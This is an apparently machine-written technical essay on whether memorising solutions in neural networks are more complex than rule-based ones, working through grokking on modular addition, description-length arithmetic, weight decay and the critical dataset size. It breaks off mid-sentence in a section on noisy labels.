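# Whether memorising solutions are more complex than generalising ones and lose to them at equal training loss

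## The argument and the background it needs

A neural network can get all its training examples right by memorising the answers case by case or by computing the rule that produced them. Only the second solution generalises, meaning that it also gets new cases right. Performance on the training examples does not distinguish the two, and large networks usually have ample room to memorise, yet in practice they often generalise. One proposed explanation is that memorising is more complex, because storing many answers takes a longer description than stating the rule behind them. If both solutions fit the training data equally well, anything in training that penalises complexity will then favour the rule. The evidence for this is good for some small tasks, but the explanation can't be tested until "complexity" is defined precisely.

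### Networks, loss and spare parameters

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes the simplest kind. Its input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by some of the parameters, adds others, applies a simple non-linear step, such as setting negative values to zero, and passes the result on. If the task has a fixed list of possible answers, the last layer produces a score for each, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

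Training starts from random parameter values and a set of examples with known answers, the training data. The usual procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly shifts every parameter a little in whichever direction lowers the error. One such shift is an update, or step; an epoch is one pass through all the training data. The error is the training loss, which for tasks of this kind is usually the cross-entropy:

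training loss = −(1/D) × Σ log p(i)

Here D is the number of training examples and p(i) is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer on example i. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 97 possible answers has a loss of about 4.57. If it assigns a probability of 0.95 to every right answer, the loss is 0.051, and at 0.99 it is 0.010. The loss reaches zero only at complete certainty, which no finite scores can produce, so a network that gets every training answer right still has a little loss.

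Researchers hold back some examples as test data to see whether a network has learned anything beyond the examples it trained on. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in "Generalization in Deep Learning", defines the "generalisation gap" as the difference between a network's fit to the training data and its fit to the test data. A network with a large gap overfits.

Modern neural networks often generalise well despite being able to memorise arbitrary data, which classical learning theory warned not to expect. An overparameterised network has enough parameters to fit its training set even if the labels were random. The survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) notes that such a network usually has infinitely many exact fits, many of them wrong on new data. About a decade ago, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that successful image classifiers could fit entirely random labels, yet the same kinds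 of network generalised well when the labels were real. The overview *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* treats this result as the central puzzle of the subject. Something other than the capacity to memorise must therefore narrow down the exact fits, and the complexity argument is one account of what that is.

### A table and a rule

Most experiments on the argument use a toy task, addition modulo a prime. It works like adding hours on a clock face, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock, except that the clock has a prime number of hours. Modulo 97, for example, 32 + 77 comes to 109, which wraps around to 12. The experimenter trains the network on a random portion of the 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums and tests it on the rest. Each number reaches the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 33 comes after 32, and the network has to work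 out the test sums from the training sums alone.

The purest memorising solution is a lookup table with one entry for each training sum. It is right on all of those sums but contains nothing about the blank cells. The rule "add the two numbers and subtract 97 if the total is 97 or more" covers every cell, and it stays the same length however many cells the experimenter reveals. Freeborn compares the two kinds of solution by description length, the number of bits in the shortest description of a solution in a stated code. On his account, a memorising system's description length grows with the size of the dataset, while that of a system that has found the regularity depends on the regularity.

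A network has no ready-made instruction for "subtract 97", so it is fair to ask what the rule looks like when it consists of parameters. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, answered this for addition modulo 113 by taking a trained network apart. Its first layer placed each number at an angle on a circle, the later layers combined the angles of a and b into the angle of a + b, and the output layer gave each candidate answer c a score of the form

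cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is a multiple of 2π/113.

The score peaks when c equals a + b modulo 113, because a full turn around the circle leaves the score unchanged. With only the lowest value of w, a neighbouring wrong answer would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The network used five values of w at once, and their waves reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

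In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) fixed the positions of the numbers on the circle in advance and needed only 20 further parameters to solve addition modulo 67. A network that they trained from scratch on the same task had 3,216 parameters and arrived at the same algorithm, spread over several frequencies. The rule is therefore "simpler" in the sense that it has a short description, but a trained network that computes it may still use many of its parameters.

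### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on tables like these. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, which is similar to the addition task, with half the table for training. The network fitted that half almost perfectly in fewer than a thousand updates, but its answers on the other half were still about as good as guesses. Most people would have called this overfitting and stopped training. The team continued and saw very little sign of generalisation before 100,000 updates, but accuracy on the unseen half became nearly perfect close to the millionth. They named this late generalisation grokking.

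The network had about 400,000 parameters for some 4,700 training examples. In a separate experiment, the team replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with answers from other equations, and the networks still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data, including the swapped answers. It is therefore very unlikely that the network stopped relying on memorised answers because it lacked the capacity to store them.

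A million updates is extreme, and the team chose the settings of that run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 per cent of the table for addition modulo 113 and saw generalisation after about 10,000 epochs. The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On one table that Power and colleagues studied, when the network saw 25 to 30 per cent of the cells, removing a further one per cent lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rose more or less together. On some operations, the networks never generalised within the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

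Researchers are still studying what sets the length of the delay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) lists representation learning, regularisation, initialisation and closeness to an exact fit among the factors linked to it. For the complexity argument, the direction of the change matters more than its timing. The network already had the training answers right when it moved to another solution that also had them right. Training accuracy cannot explain that move, so grokking is an unusually clean case for studying what does.

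### Shah's explanation

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, proposed an explanation in his Alignment Newsletter in 2021, when the grokking result was new. He offered it as a guess, in three steps:

1. Functions that memorise the data perfectly, with probability 1 on each right answer, are "very complicated, nonlinear, and wonky". The memorising functions that training finds in practice do not get that far, and stall at a probability of, say, 0.95.
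2. The generalising function is much simpler, so training can easily push it to 0.99.
3. Gradient descent reaches a memorising function quickly and then moves about mostly at random. Once it hits upon the generalising function it soon becomes confident in it, and after that it hardly moves.

The step from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the loss to about a fifth, from 0.051 to 0.010. This reduction is small in absolute terms, but it is most of what the model can still gain on the training data.

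Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, doubted that memorising is complicated. A network only needs a set of keys and values, in which each key detects one input and triggers the stored answer, and most architectures can implement that easily. Shah replied in the comments that such a system is easy for people to understand but still takes many parameters, and that only one training example supports each key and value pair, which makes it plausible that training leaves these pairs a little short of full confidence. He added that a memorising solution with probability 1 on every answer would have no gradient, so the network would stay there, and it evidently does not. This second point shows only that some gradient remains. The cross-entropy gradient on the right answer's score is proportional in size to 1 − p, where p is the probability given to that answer, so it is small but not zero at 0.95, and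 still not zero at 0.999. Separate evidence is needed to show that memorisation stalls because it is complicated.

Pope also objected to the claim of speed in the third step. The famous plot has a logarithmic time axis, which makes the rise look abrupt. On his reading, test accuracy rose between about step 30,000 and about step 800,000, or three quarters of the whole run. Shah agreed that he had simplified, and attributed the slowness to the tiny gradients that remain once a network has memorised its data. The evidence against the random wandering is stronger. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular machinery for addition grew gradually inside the network well before test accuracy jumped, which is hard to reconcile with a blind search that finds the answer by chance.

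Shah himself saw the biggest problem in what the theory implies about larger networks. If memorising functions stall because they are complicated, a larger network, with more room for complicated functions, should help them most, and should do little for the generalising function, which needs little room. Yet Shah expected that in practice a larger network would help the generalising function. He thought the theory might be rescued by the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that would train well on their own. A more general reply is that a large network can have room for every solution and still have a soft bias towards simple ones, as Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. However, Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that larger networks also memorise the same data faster.

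### Four premises

In Shah's version the two solutions end at different training losses. Many later versions compare them at the same loss and ask which costs less. These are two views of one trade-off, because a solution that pays more for each gain in confidence will either stop at a lower confidence or run up a larger bill to reach the same one. But the equal-loss version brings out an assumption that is easy to miss in the original. If two solutions have exactly the same training loss, the loss gives no reason to move from one to the other, and the whole weight of the argument falls on some additional charge for complexity. Spelled out, it has four premises:

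Premise 1: The cost of a memorising solution grows with the number of training examples.

Premise 2: The cost of the generalising solution does not.

Premise 3: Training charges for that cost.

Premise 4: There is enough training data for the difference to count.

All four appear in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), in which Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the 2021 guess into a theory with testable predictions. They reason that a network that already computes the rule will get a new training example right without changing. A network that has memorised its examples will almost certainly get the new one wrong, and has to add something to store it. With enough examples, the memorising solution therefore becomes the more complex of the two, even if it started out simpler.

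The claims about what storing costs and what the rule costs concern solutions. They would be true or false of two networks that someone had built by hand, and no training run is needed to check them. The claim that there is a charge concerns training, and one tests it by changing how training works. Varma and colleagues locate the charge in weight decay, a penalty proportional to the squared size of the parameters, so that training minimises

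cross-entropy + (α/2) × (parameter norm)²,

where the parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters and α sets the strength of the penalty. The best-known run of Power and colleagues used no weight decay at all, however. Nanda and colleagues, on the other hand, found no grokking on their task without some form of regularisation. If complexity explains both results, the division run must have had a charge from some other source.

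A lookup table takes more bits to describe as it gets longer, but weight decay penalises parameter norm, and a solution with a long description need not have a large norm. Showing that memorisation takes a growing number of bits therefore doesn't show that weight decay disfavours it. This is why the experiments of Varma and colleagues on parameter norm matter.

The amount of data matters because a rule has some complexity too. With very few examples, fewer than five, say, Varma and colleagues expect storing the answers to be simpler than building any machinery to compute them. The two solutions are equally complex at the critical dataset size, which is somewhere above that. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes memorisation as the rational solution when there are too few data to justify the complexity of a structured model. A network that memorises a handful of sums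 is therefore consistent with the argument. A network would be harder to explain if it kept its memorised answers well above the critical size, despite a penalty on complexity and enough training time to find the rule.

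## What it costs to store the answers and what it costs to compute the rule

The first two premises of the argument are that the description of a memorising solution gets longer with every training example and that the description of the rule does not. Bits are the natural unit of length, because they apply equally to a table, a computer program and a trained network. For addition modulo 113, a table of the training answers takes about 26,100 bits. The rule's length is harder to measure, because it ranges from under a hundred bits to tens of thousands, depending on the language used to write it.

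### The price of a table

Suppose that a training set has n examples, that each example has one of K possible answers, and that the answers are random. There are Kⁿ ways to fill in such a table. A code that covers all of them needs a different string of zeros and ones for each table, and there are only 2^L strings of length L. The strings therefore have to be about

L = log₂(Kⁿ) = n log₂ K

bits long. Simply numbering the tables achieves this length. With three examples and four possible answers, for instance, there are 64 tables, and six bits pick out any one of them. A cleverer code can shorten a few tables but not many, because short strings are scarce: fewer than one table in 500 can have a description ten or more bits below n log₂ K. Almost every random table is therefore incompressible, and each further example adds log₂ K bits to the bill.

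The table for addition modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 cells, and Nanda and colleagues used 30 per cent of them, or 3,831, for training. Each answer is one of 113 numbers, so it takes log₂ 113 = 6.82 bits to store. All the training answers together take 3,831 × 6.82, or about 26,100 bits, a little over three kilobytes. Listing which cells are in the training set would take roughly another 11,200 bits, but a memorising solution doesn't need that list because it can give any answer on the other cells.

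Sums are not random, and storing them takes 26,100 bits only if the solution ignores every pattern in them. A network that used just the fact that a + b equals b + a would need about 3,260 separate entries instead of 3,831, but it would already have learned part of the rule.

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, makes the idea of a pattern precise. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, contrast a string of N ones with a random string of N digits. A program that prints the ones needs little more than the number N, which takes about log₂ N bits. The shortest program for the random string has to contain the string itself, so it takes about N bits. No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but compression gives an upper bound, because a compressed file together with its decompressor is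 a program that prints the original.

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, applies the same thinking to models of data. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) sets it out, the best model is the one that minimises

L(M) + L(D | M),

the bits for the model plus the bits for the data once one has the model. A model that guesses evenly among the 113 answers costs almost nothing, but it leaves all 26,100 bits of answers still to send. A lookup table brings the second term down to zero and puts the same 26,100 bits into the first, so, as DeMoss and colleagues point out, it compresses nothing. With the rule, both terms are small. In the programming language Python, (a+b)%113 is nine characters, or 72 bits, and no answers remain to send.

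### From bits to parameters

A network stores its answers in parameters, so we need to know how many parameters 26,100 bits would fill. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how many bits a language model can store per parameter. They trained small models on sequences of random tokens, the units of text that such models read and write. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. The sequences followed no rule, so a model could predict them better than chance only if it had stored something about them.

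The team measured how much the model had memorised by taking the dataset's true information content, 704 bits per sequence, and subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the dataset using the trained model's predictions. The number of bits needed is the sum of −log₂ p over all the tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

The models had the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2, with one to eight layers and between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and each trained for a million updates. As the team added sequences, the memorised total rose to a ceiling, which the team took as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters could hold about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 random sequences. Across the models, capacity was between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per parameter.

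At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing the table of sums takes about 7,300 parameters. The network of Nanda and colleagues had about 226,000, adding up its layers, so the table would have taken up about 3 per cent of it.

This conversion is rough. Gradient descent does not necessarily find the best way to pack data into a network, so Morris and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, and individual models ranged from about 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter. Other methods give lower values. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts. At that rate, the table would need 13,000 parameters. Song and Ye measured 0.785 bits per parameter on small transformers with random labels, which would raise the requirement to about 33,000. The network that learned addition modulo 113 had nearly seven times that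 many parameters.

### Few parameters with many digits

DeMoss and colleagues note that a network has the same number of parameters before training, after memorising and after generalising, so counting parameters, though simpler than counting bits, cannot distinguish these stages. A single parameter can also store any amount of information if it has enough digits.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, took this to its limit. They proved that a network with roughly √N parameters can memorise any N labelled points, as long as no two points lie too close together. Their construction has three stages:

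1. The first layers project the inputs onto a line and stretch it until any two points are at least 2 apart.
2. The next layers divide the line into about √N intervals, with about √N points in each. Every interval comes with two very long whole numbers, which are parameters of the network. The digits of one spell out the positions of the interval's points, one after another, and the digits of the other spell out their labels in the same order.
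3. The last layers read the first number block by block until a block matches the position of the input. They then output the corresponding block of the second number.

This is still a lookup table, with its entries packed into the digits of a few enormous parameters. The square root of 3,831 is about 62, so, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, 62 parameters could store the training sums if each held about 420 bits. Networks normally use 16 or 32 bits per parameter.

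The packing saves parameters but not bits, as Vardi and colleagues show with a counting argument like the one for tables. Describing a network with W parameters of B bits each takes roughly W × (B + log W) bits, where the log W term covers which neurons each parameter connects. Descriptions of that length can specify only a limited number of networks, and there must be a different network for each possible labelling of N points. So W × B must be at least about N, up to logarithmic factors. The network can have N parameters with a few bits each, √N parameters with √N bits each, or anything in between. The number of parameters varies greatly over this range but the total number of bits barely changes, which is the main reason to prefer bits as the measure. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) also uses parameters times bits per parameter to estimate the size of a transformer.

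Ordinary training seems to store far less per parameter than this kind of packing allows. When Morris and colleagues switched from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The square-root result concerns arbitrary labels. If the labels come from a fixed source, the number of parameters needed to fit them can stop growing as the training set gets larger. *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) calls any network that fits its training data a memorisation network, whether it uses a table or a rule. It proves that for each source of data with two classes that always keep a minimum distance from each other, a constant number of parameters is enough for some network to fit a training set of any size. Networks with about √N parameters can fit the same data and still do badly on new cases.

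This is the second premise stated as a theorem, at least if we measure complexity by the number of parameters. It guarantees only that the small network exists. No efficient algorithm can construct these networks in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

### What the rule costs inside a transformer

Computing the rule may still take a lot of resources, even if the amount is constant. For modular addition, the circular algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found shows what is needed. It places a number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. The calculation runs as follows.

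1. The first layer looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for each frequency.
2. The middle layers combine these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For every candidate answer c, the output layer computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

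4. It adds up the results for all frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

If a = 100 and b = 50, the sum is 150 and the right answer is 37. Since 150 − 37 = 113, the angle in step 3 is a whole number of turns at every frequency, and every cosine equals 1. Step 3 is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, which it can store as parameters. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies quantities that both change with the input.

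The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To run the algorithm, it has to store:

- its choice of frequencies. There are 56 to choose from, because k and 113 − k give the same cosines, and so about 3.8 million sets of five. Picking one takes 22 bits.
- a cosine and a sine for each of the 113 input numbers at each of the five frequencies, which makes 1,130 values.
- another 1,130 values for the 113 candidate answers.
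- the connections in the middle layers that carry out the multiplications approximately. Most of the 512 neurons there take part: for 433 of them, a simple formula in a single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in their activity.

Nothing on this list gets longer when the training set grows. The tables of cosines and sines grow only in proportion to the prime p, if five frequencies are still enough, while a table of 30 per cent of all sums grows in proportion to p² log p.

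The list also leaves out much of what the network contains. The combined map from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores is a matrix of 57,856 numbers. Nanda and colleagues reproduced it, with an error below 0.55 per cent, from ten waves over the candidate answers, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Each wave needs 512 coefficients, so 5,120 numbers and a formula are enough to approximate the whole matrix.

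They then checked that these ten directions were the ones that mattered. When they kept only the neuron activity along the ten directions, the loss fell by half. When they removed only that activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly. Counting all 226,000 parameters therefore greatly overstates the complexity of what the network computes.

### Short in which language?

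The number of bits the list takes depends on how it is written down. As ordinary 16-bit numbers, the 2,260 cosines and sines take about 36,000 bits, which is more than the table of answers. But they follow a formula, so in a language with a built-in cosine, a line of code and the 22 bits for the frequencies can replace them all. The network that Pearce and colleagues built for addition modulo 67 has only 20 parameters for a similar reason: the experimenters supplied the positions on the circle and did not count them. The rule takes only nine characters in Python because the language already contains addition and remainders.

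Kolmogorov complexity avoids the problem only for very long strings, where the choice of programming language makes a negligible difference. Any general-purpose language can run a translator for any other, so changing the language adds at most the length of the translator. At the scale of 26,100 bits, that addition matters, because a translator of 50,000 bits could reverse the ranking of the two solutions.

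A single-pass transformer isn't a general-purpose language, because it can only carry out a fixed number of steps. The guarantee does hold for looped networks, which run the same layers repeatedly. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows how to write any program into the parameters of such a network, by storing the program's bits in a matrix and adding a small circuit to read them. So every short program has a simple counterpart among the looped network's possible settings, but may not have one in a single-pass transformer.

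The operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 takes just a few more symbols to write than addition does, yet the transformers that Power and colleagues trained on it only memorised the training examples. The operation may have no compact form in a small transformer, or it may have one that training failed to find.

The choice of language also affects how many bits the table takes. The training answers follow the rule, so a program given the list of training sums can print all the answers by applying the rule to each sum. Given that list, the shortest description of the answers is therefore no longer than the rule. Storing the answers case by case, as a memorising network does, takes 26,100 bits. Random labels follow no rule, so their shortest description is about as long as the case-by-case table.

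Even in the ideal language, the memorising solution still takes more bits to describe than the rule. Comparing its answers with the rule's would show which sums it gets right, and these are the training sums plus a few it gets right by chance. Its description therefore cannot be much shorter than the list of training sums, which takes about 11,200 bits if the experimenter chose them at random. The rule takes under a hundred bits. The size of this gap depends heavily on the language used.

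### Compressing networks during training

All of these figures are for idealised solutions. DeMoss and colleagues set out to measure the description length of real networks during training. Ordinary file compression is nearly useless for this because the parameters are full of random digits left over from their starting values and from training, so the compressed file stays about the same size throughout.

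DeMoss and colleagues address this by discarding detail in the parameters that makes little difference to the training loss, much as the JPEG format discards image detail that people do not notice. They first replace each matrix of parameters with one of lower rank, which is a sum of a few patterns, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. A 113 × 512 matrix that needs only ten such patterns shrinks from 57,856 numbers to 6,250. Next they round the remaining numbers. If the training loss has changed by less than a set tolerance, they compress the result with the standard program bzip2 and record the file size. An automatic search repeats the procedure with different degrees of simplification and rounding, and keeps the smallest file that stays within the tolerance. These files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from ordinary compression.

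The team trained transformers with one or two layers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, using 20 or 30 per cent of the table. On all four operations, the compressed size of the regularised networks rose while they memorised the training data, peaked at around that point, and fell as they began to generalise. Without regularisation, the size rose and stayed high, and the networks never generalised.

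This result is expected if memorising solutions are more complex, but it is partly a product of the set-up. The main experiments combined weight decay with random noise in the parameters, which wipes out fine digits, and a penalty that pushes the matrices towards low rank. A compressor that works by rounding and lowering rank will naturally do well on networks trained this way. Networks trained with weight decay alone are a fairer test. They also generalised, but were less compressible than the networks trained with all three.

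The compression method mattered here too. When DeMoss and colleagues used rounding without the low-rank step, the files were about twice as large, and networks with only weight decay no longer showed the rise and fall in complexity on addition and subtraction. The drop in complexity can be detected only with a compressor that can exploit the structure of the generalising solution.

The tolerance was usually 1 in natural-logarithm units, which allows a network with almost no loss to deteriorate until its typical probability for the right answer is only about 0.37. The simplified network is still much better than an even guess, which has a loss of 4.73, but it is hardly the same solution at the same training loss. Reassuringly, the rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances.

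Finally, the size of a compressed file is only an upper bound on the length of a network's shortest description. A large file may just mean that the compressor missed a shorter one. For the networks that stayed large without regularisation, some of the remaining size could be noise that the method failed to remove.

The team also put their sizes into a standard formula that limits the error on new cases:

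test error ≤ training error + √((C + 2 log C + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here C is the Kolmogorov complexity of the network, n is the number of examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Even with no training error, C must be below about two bits per example for the formula to rule anything out. None of the networks gave a useful bound, including those that had generalised perfectly. The measurements are therefore better evidence of whether complexity rises or falls than of its absolute level.

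Prequential coding is another way to estimate a solution's description length, and it doesn't require compressing any parameters. A sender transmits the training answers one at a time, encoding each with the predictions of a network trained on the earlier ones. The receiver trains an identical copy, so the sender never has to transmit the parameters. The regret is the total number of bits sent minus the number the answers would take under the final network, and it roughly measures the information that went into the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, in a code that depends on the training algorithm.

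With random labels, earlier answers never help to predict the next one, so each takes at least log₂ K bits on average and the total is at least n log₂ K, the same as for the table. With modular addition, each new answer takes around 6.82 bits, or more if the network is confidently wrong, until the network generalises, and almost none after that. If generalisation takes 3,831 sums, the total by then is somewhere above 26,100 bits, and the remaining 8,938 sums add very little. On this measure, the number of bits a rule takes depends on how much data the network needs to learn it, so a rule that can be written in nine characters of Python can take as many bits as the table it replaces.

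## When the cheaper solution wins at equal training loss

Training loss and description length come in different units, but the two-part code measures both in bits, so they can be compared. The case of equal training loss then takes one line to prove. It is harder to work out how much data the rule needs before it gives the shorter code, and what happens when some of the training answers are wrong.

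### The two-part code as an adjusted loss

The two-part code is the message length that the minimum description length principle minimises: the bits for a network M plus the bits for the training answers given M. At −log₂ p bits for an answer with probability p, it comes to

L(M) + L(D | M) = L(M) + Σ −log₂ p(i).

The sum on the right is the training loss in other units. Cross-entropy uses natural logarithms and averages over the n examples, so the sum equals n × training loss / ln 2. Multiplying the whole message length by ln 2 / n gives

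training loss + (ln 2 / n) × L(M).

This is one case of an expressivity-adjusted loss, which adds to the training loss a charge for how much of the network's expressive capacity a solution uses:

expressivity-adjusted loss = training loss + λ × C(M).

Here C(M) is the capacity used and λ is the penalty per unit. In the two-part code, C(M) is the description length in bits and λ is ln 2 / n. Weight decay instead penalises the squared parameter norm.

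With 3,831 training sums modulo 113, λ is about 0.00018 per bit. The lookup table takes 26,100 bits, so its penalty is 4.73, the same as the training loss from guessing uniformly among the 113 possible answers. The nine-character rule's penalty is 0.013.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) minimised this sum directly in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They used small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and predict the next. In one of their artificial languages, each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They started from a network that predicts this language perfectly and takes 139 bits to describe. A genetic algorithm then mutated its connections and weights and kept the variants with the best score.

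When the score included the network's description length, the search ended with another 139-bit network. When the score was the training loss alone, with a limit on network size, the search ended with a 430-bit network. This network encoded the training strings in about 44 fewer bits but took 291 more bits to describe. Its loss on test strings was 13 per cent above the optimum, and it gave some correct symbols a probability of zero.

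### Any positive charge breaks the tie

Let a lookup table T and a rule R have the same training loss ℓ. The difference between their adjusted losses is

(ℓ + λ C(T)) − (ℓ + λ C(R)) = λ (C(T) − C(R)).

The rule wins whenever λ is positive and the table is the more complex solution. The size of a positive λ affects only how much the rule wins by. If λ is zero, the two tie.

Two trained networks will rarely have exactly the same loss, but they don't need to. Suppose that the table gives every right answer a probability of 0.99 and the rule manages only 0.95. Over 3,831 examples, the table's better fit is worth about 230 bits. Its description is some 26,000 bits longer, so under the two-part code the rule still wins easily. (Larger differences in loss can reverse the result, as a later section discusses.)

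The proof compares only the table and the rule (a+b)%113, but a learner that minimises the adjusted loss chooses among all solutions, so the rule must beat the others too. The program a+b is shorter than the rule and gives the right answer on the 50.4 per cent of cells where the sum does not wrap around. If the training set happens to contain only such cells, a+b fits it as well as the rule does and wins because it is shorter. The chance of this is about 13 per cent with three random training sums and practically zero with 3,831.

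### The critical dataset size

Storing n answers case by case costs n log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible answers. If the rule costs R bits, the two solutions cost the same when n log₂ K = R, which gives the critical dataset size:

n* = R / log₂ K.

The threshold n* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule divided by the bits per label. With fewer than n* examples, the table takes fewer bits than the rule. Each example beyond n* increases the rule's advantage by log₂ K bits.

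For addition modulo 113, each label takes 6.82 bits. If the rule takes 72 bits, as in Python, the critical size is about 11 sums. If it takes 36,000 bits, the length of its cosines and sines written as 16-bit numbers, the critical size is about 5,300 sums, or 41 per cent of the whole table. Nanda and colleagues' network generalised after training on 30 per cent of the table. If the argument explains why it did, the effective length of the rule must have been below 26,100 bits. The formula is only as accurate as the figure for R, and researchers have had to measure the critical size by experiment, usually with parameter norm in place of bits.

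The penalty can also be too large. Suppose λ is γ times the two-part rate. The total for guessing evenly is still n log₂ K bits, and the total for the rule is now γR. The rule beats guessing only if γ is below n log₂ K / R, which equals n / n*. With ten times the critical amount of data, the penalty can be up to ten times the two-part rate before guessing does better. Any positive penalty favours the rule over the table, but only a penalty below this limit favours the rule over guessing.

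### The same trade with a fixed budget

Instead of fixing the loss and comparing the costs, one can fix the cost and compare the losses. Suppose that a solution may use at most B bits. If it treats the answers as unrelated, the two parts of the message must still add up to at least n log₂ K bits on average, because random answers cannot be compressed. Its average loss is therefore at least

log₂ K − B/n bits per example.

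Limited to 13,050 bits, half of what the table needs, a memorising solution can store half of the sums and guess the rest, which gives a training loss of 2.36 nats. A rule that needs fewer than 13,050 bits can bring the loss close to zero, so the simpler solution has the lower training loss.

Shah's original guess in the Alignment Newsletter takes this form, with memorising functions stalling at a probability of about 0.95 and the generalising function going on to 0.99. Description length explains that stall poorly. A probability of 0.95 on every correct answer leaves 0.074 bits of each 6.82-bit label unstored, or about 1 per cent. A shortage of bits would stop a network there only if its capacity fell short of the full table by almost exactly that much. A penalty on parameter norm is a more promising explanation, since raising a network's confidence generally means enlarging its parameters.

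### Why the shortest fit generalises on clean data

There remain the other rivals, such as a+b, that fit the training data and are wrong elsewhere. A counting argument deals with them. Fewer than 2^(s+1) networks have a description of s bits or less. A network that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs gets n independently drawn training examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance that any network this short is this bad and still fits the data is therefore below

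2^(s+1) × (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the true rule takes s bits, the shortest fit takes at most s bits too, so the bound applies to it. With a 72-bit rule and 3,831 examples, the shortest fit has at most about a two in a trillion chance of being wrong on more than 2 per cent of inputs. With a 36,000-bit rule, the bound gives no useful guarantee. The calculation does not depend on how many parameters the networks have.

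In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) turned this reasoning into a theorem about ordinary feedforward networks. They define a small programming language with loops, conditions, and addition and comparison of whole numbers, and show how to translate any program in it into a network. A loop becomes a block of layers that repeats many times. The resulting network can be enormous, but its description stays short because the code used to describe it has a symbol for "repeat this block".

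For a program with L lines and V variables, whose values never exceed B, the description takes at most a constant times L³V² log B symbols. The theorem assumes that the training inputs are independent draws from one distribution and that the program produces every label without error. The shortest network that fits n such examples is then wrong on new ones with a probability of at most

constant × L³V² ln B / n.

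Their main example is testing whether a number is prime. The training set consists of n random whole numbers between 1 and N, each labelled prime or not prime. The program has 11 lines and 9 variables, and the error of the shortest fitting network is on the order of ln N / n. Minimising the description is enough to find a network that tests for primes, even though the learner is told nothing about divisors.

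A network that always answers "not prime" is wrong only about once in every ln N numbers, so n has to be well above (ln N)² for the result to mean much. The factor L³V² is also large, about 108,000 here. Even if the unspecified constant is 1, guaranteeing fewer errors than that network makes on numbers up to a million would take 41 million examples, far more than there are numbers. For numbers up to a trillion, about 165 million examples are enough, or less than one number in 6,000. Chatterjee and Sudijono expect a tighter analysis to lower the dependence on L and V.

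### Wrong labels, and the rule plus its exceptions

All of this assumes that the training answers are correct. If some are wrong, the rule alone can't reach zero training loss, but the rule plus a list of exceptions can, so that is the main alternative to compare with the lookup table.

Suppose that a random 10 per cent of the answers modulo 113 are wrong. Recording whether each example is an exception takes

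−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits.

This quantity is the binary entropy, H(0.1). Recording the wrong answer for each exception, one of 112 possibilities, takes another 6.81 bits. Only one example in ten is an exception, so this adds 0.68 bits per example on average. The exceptions therefore take about 1.15 bits per example, compared with 6.82 for the table. Over 3,831 examples, that is about 4,400 bits plus the length of the rule, compared with about 26,100 bits for the table.

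The critical dataset size rises, because each example now saves only 5.67 bits:

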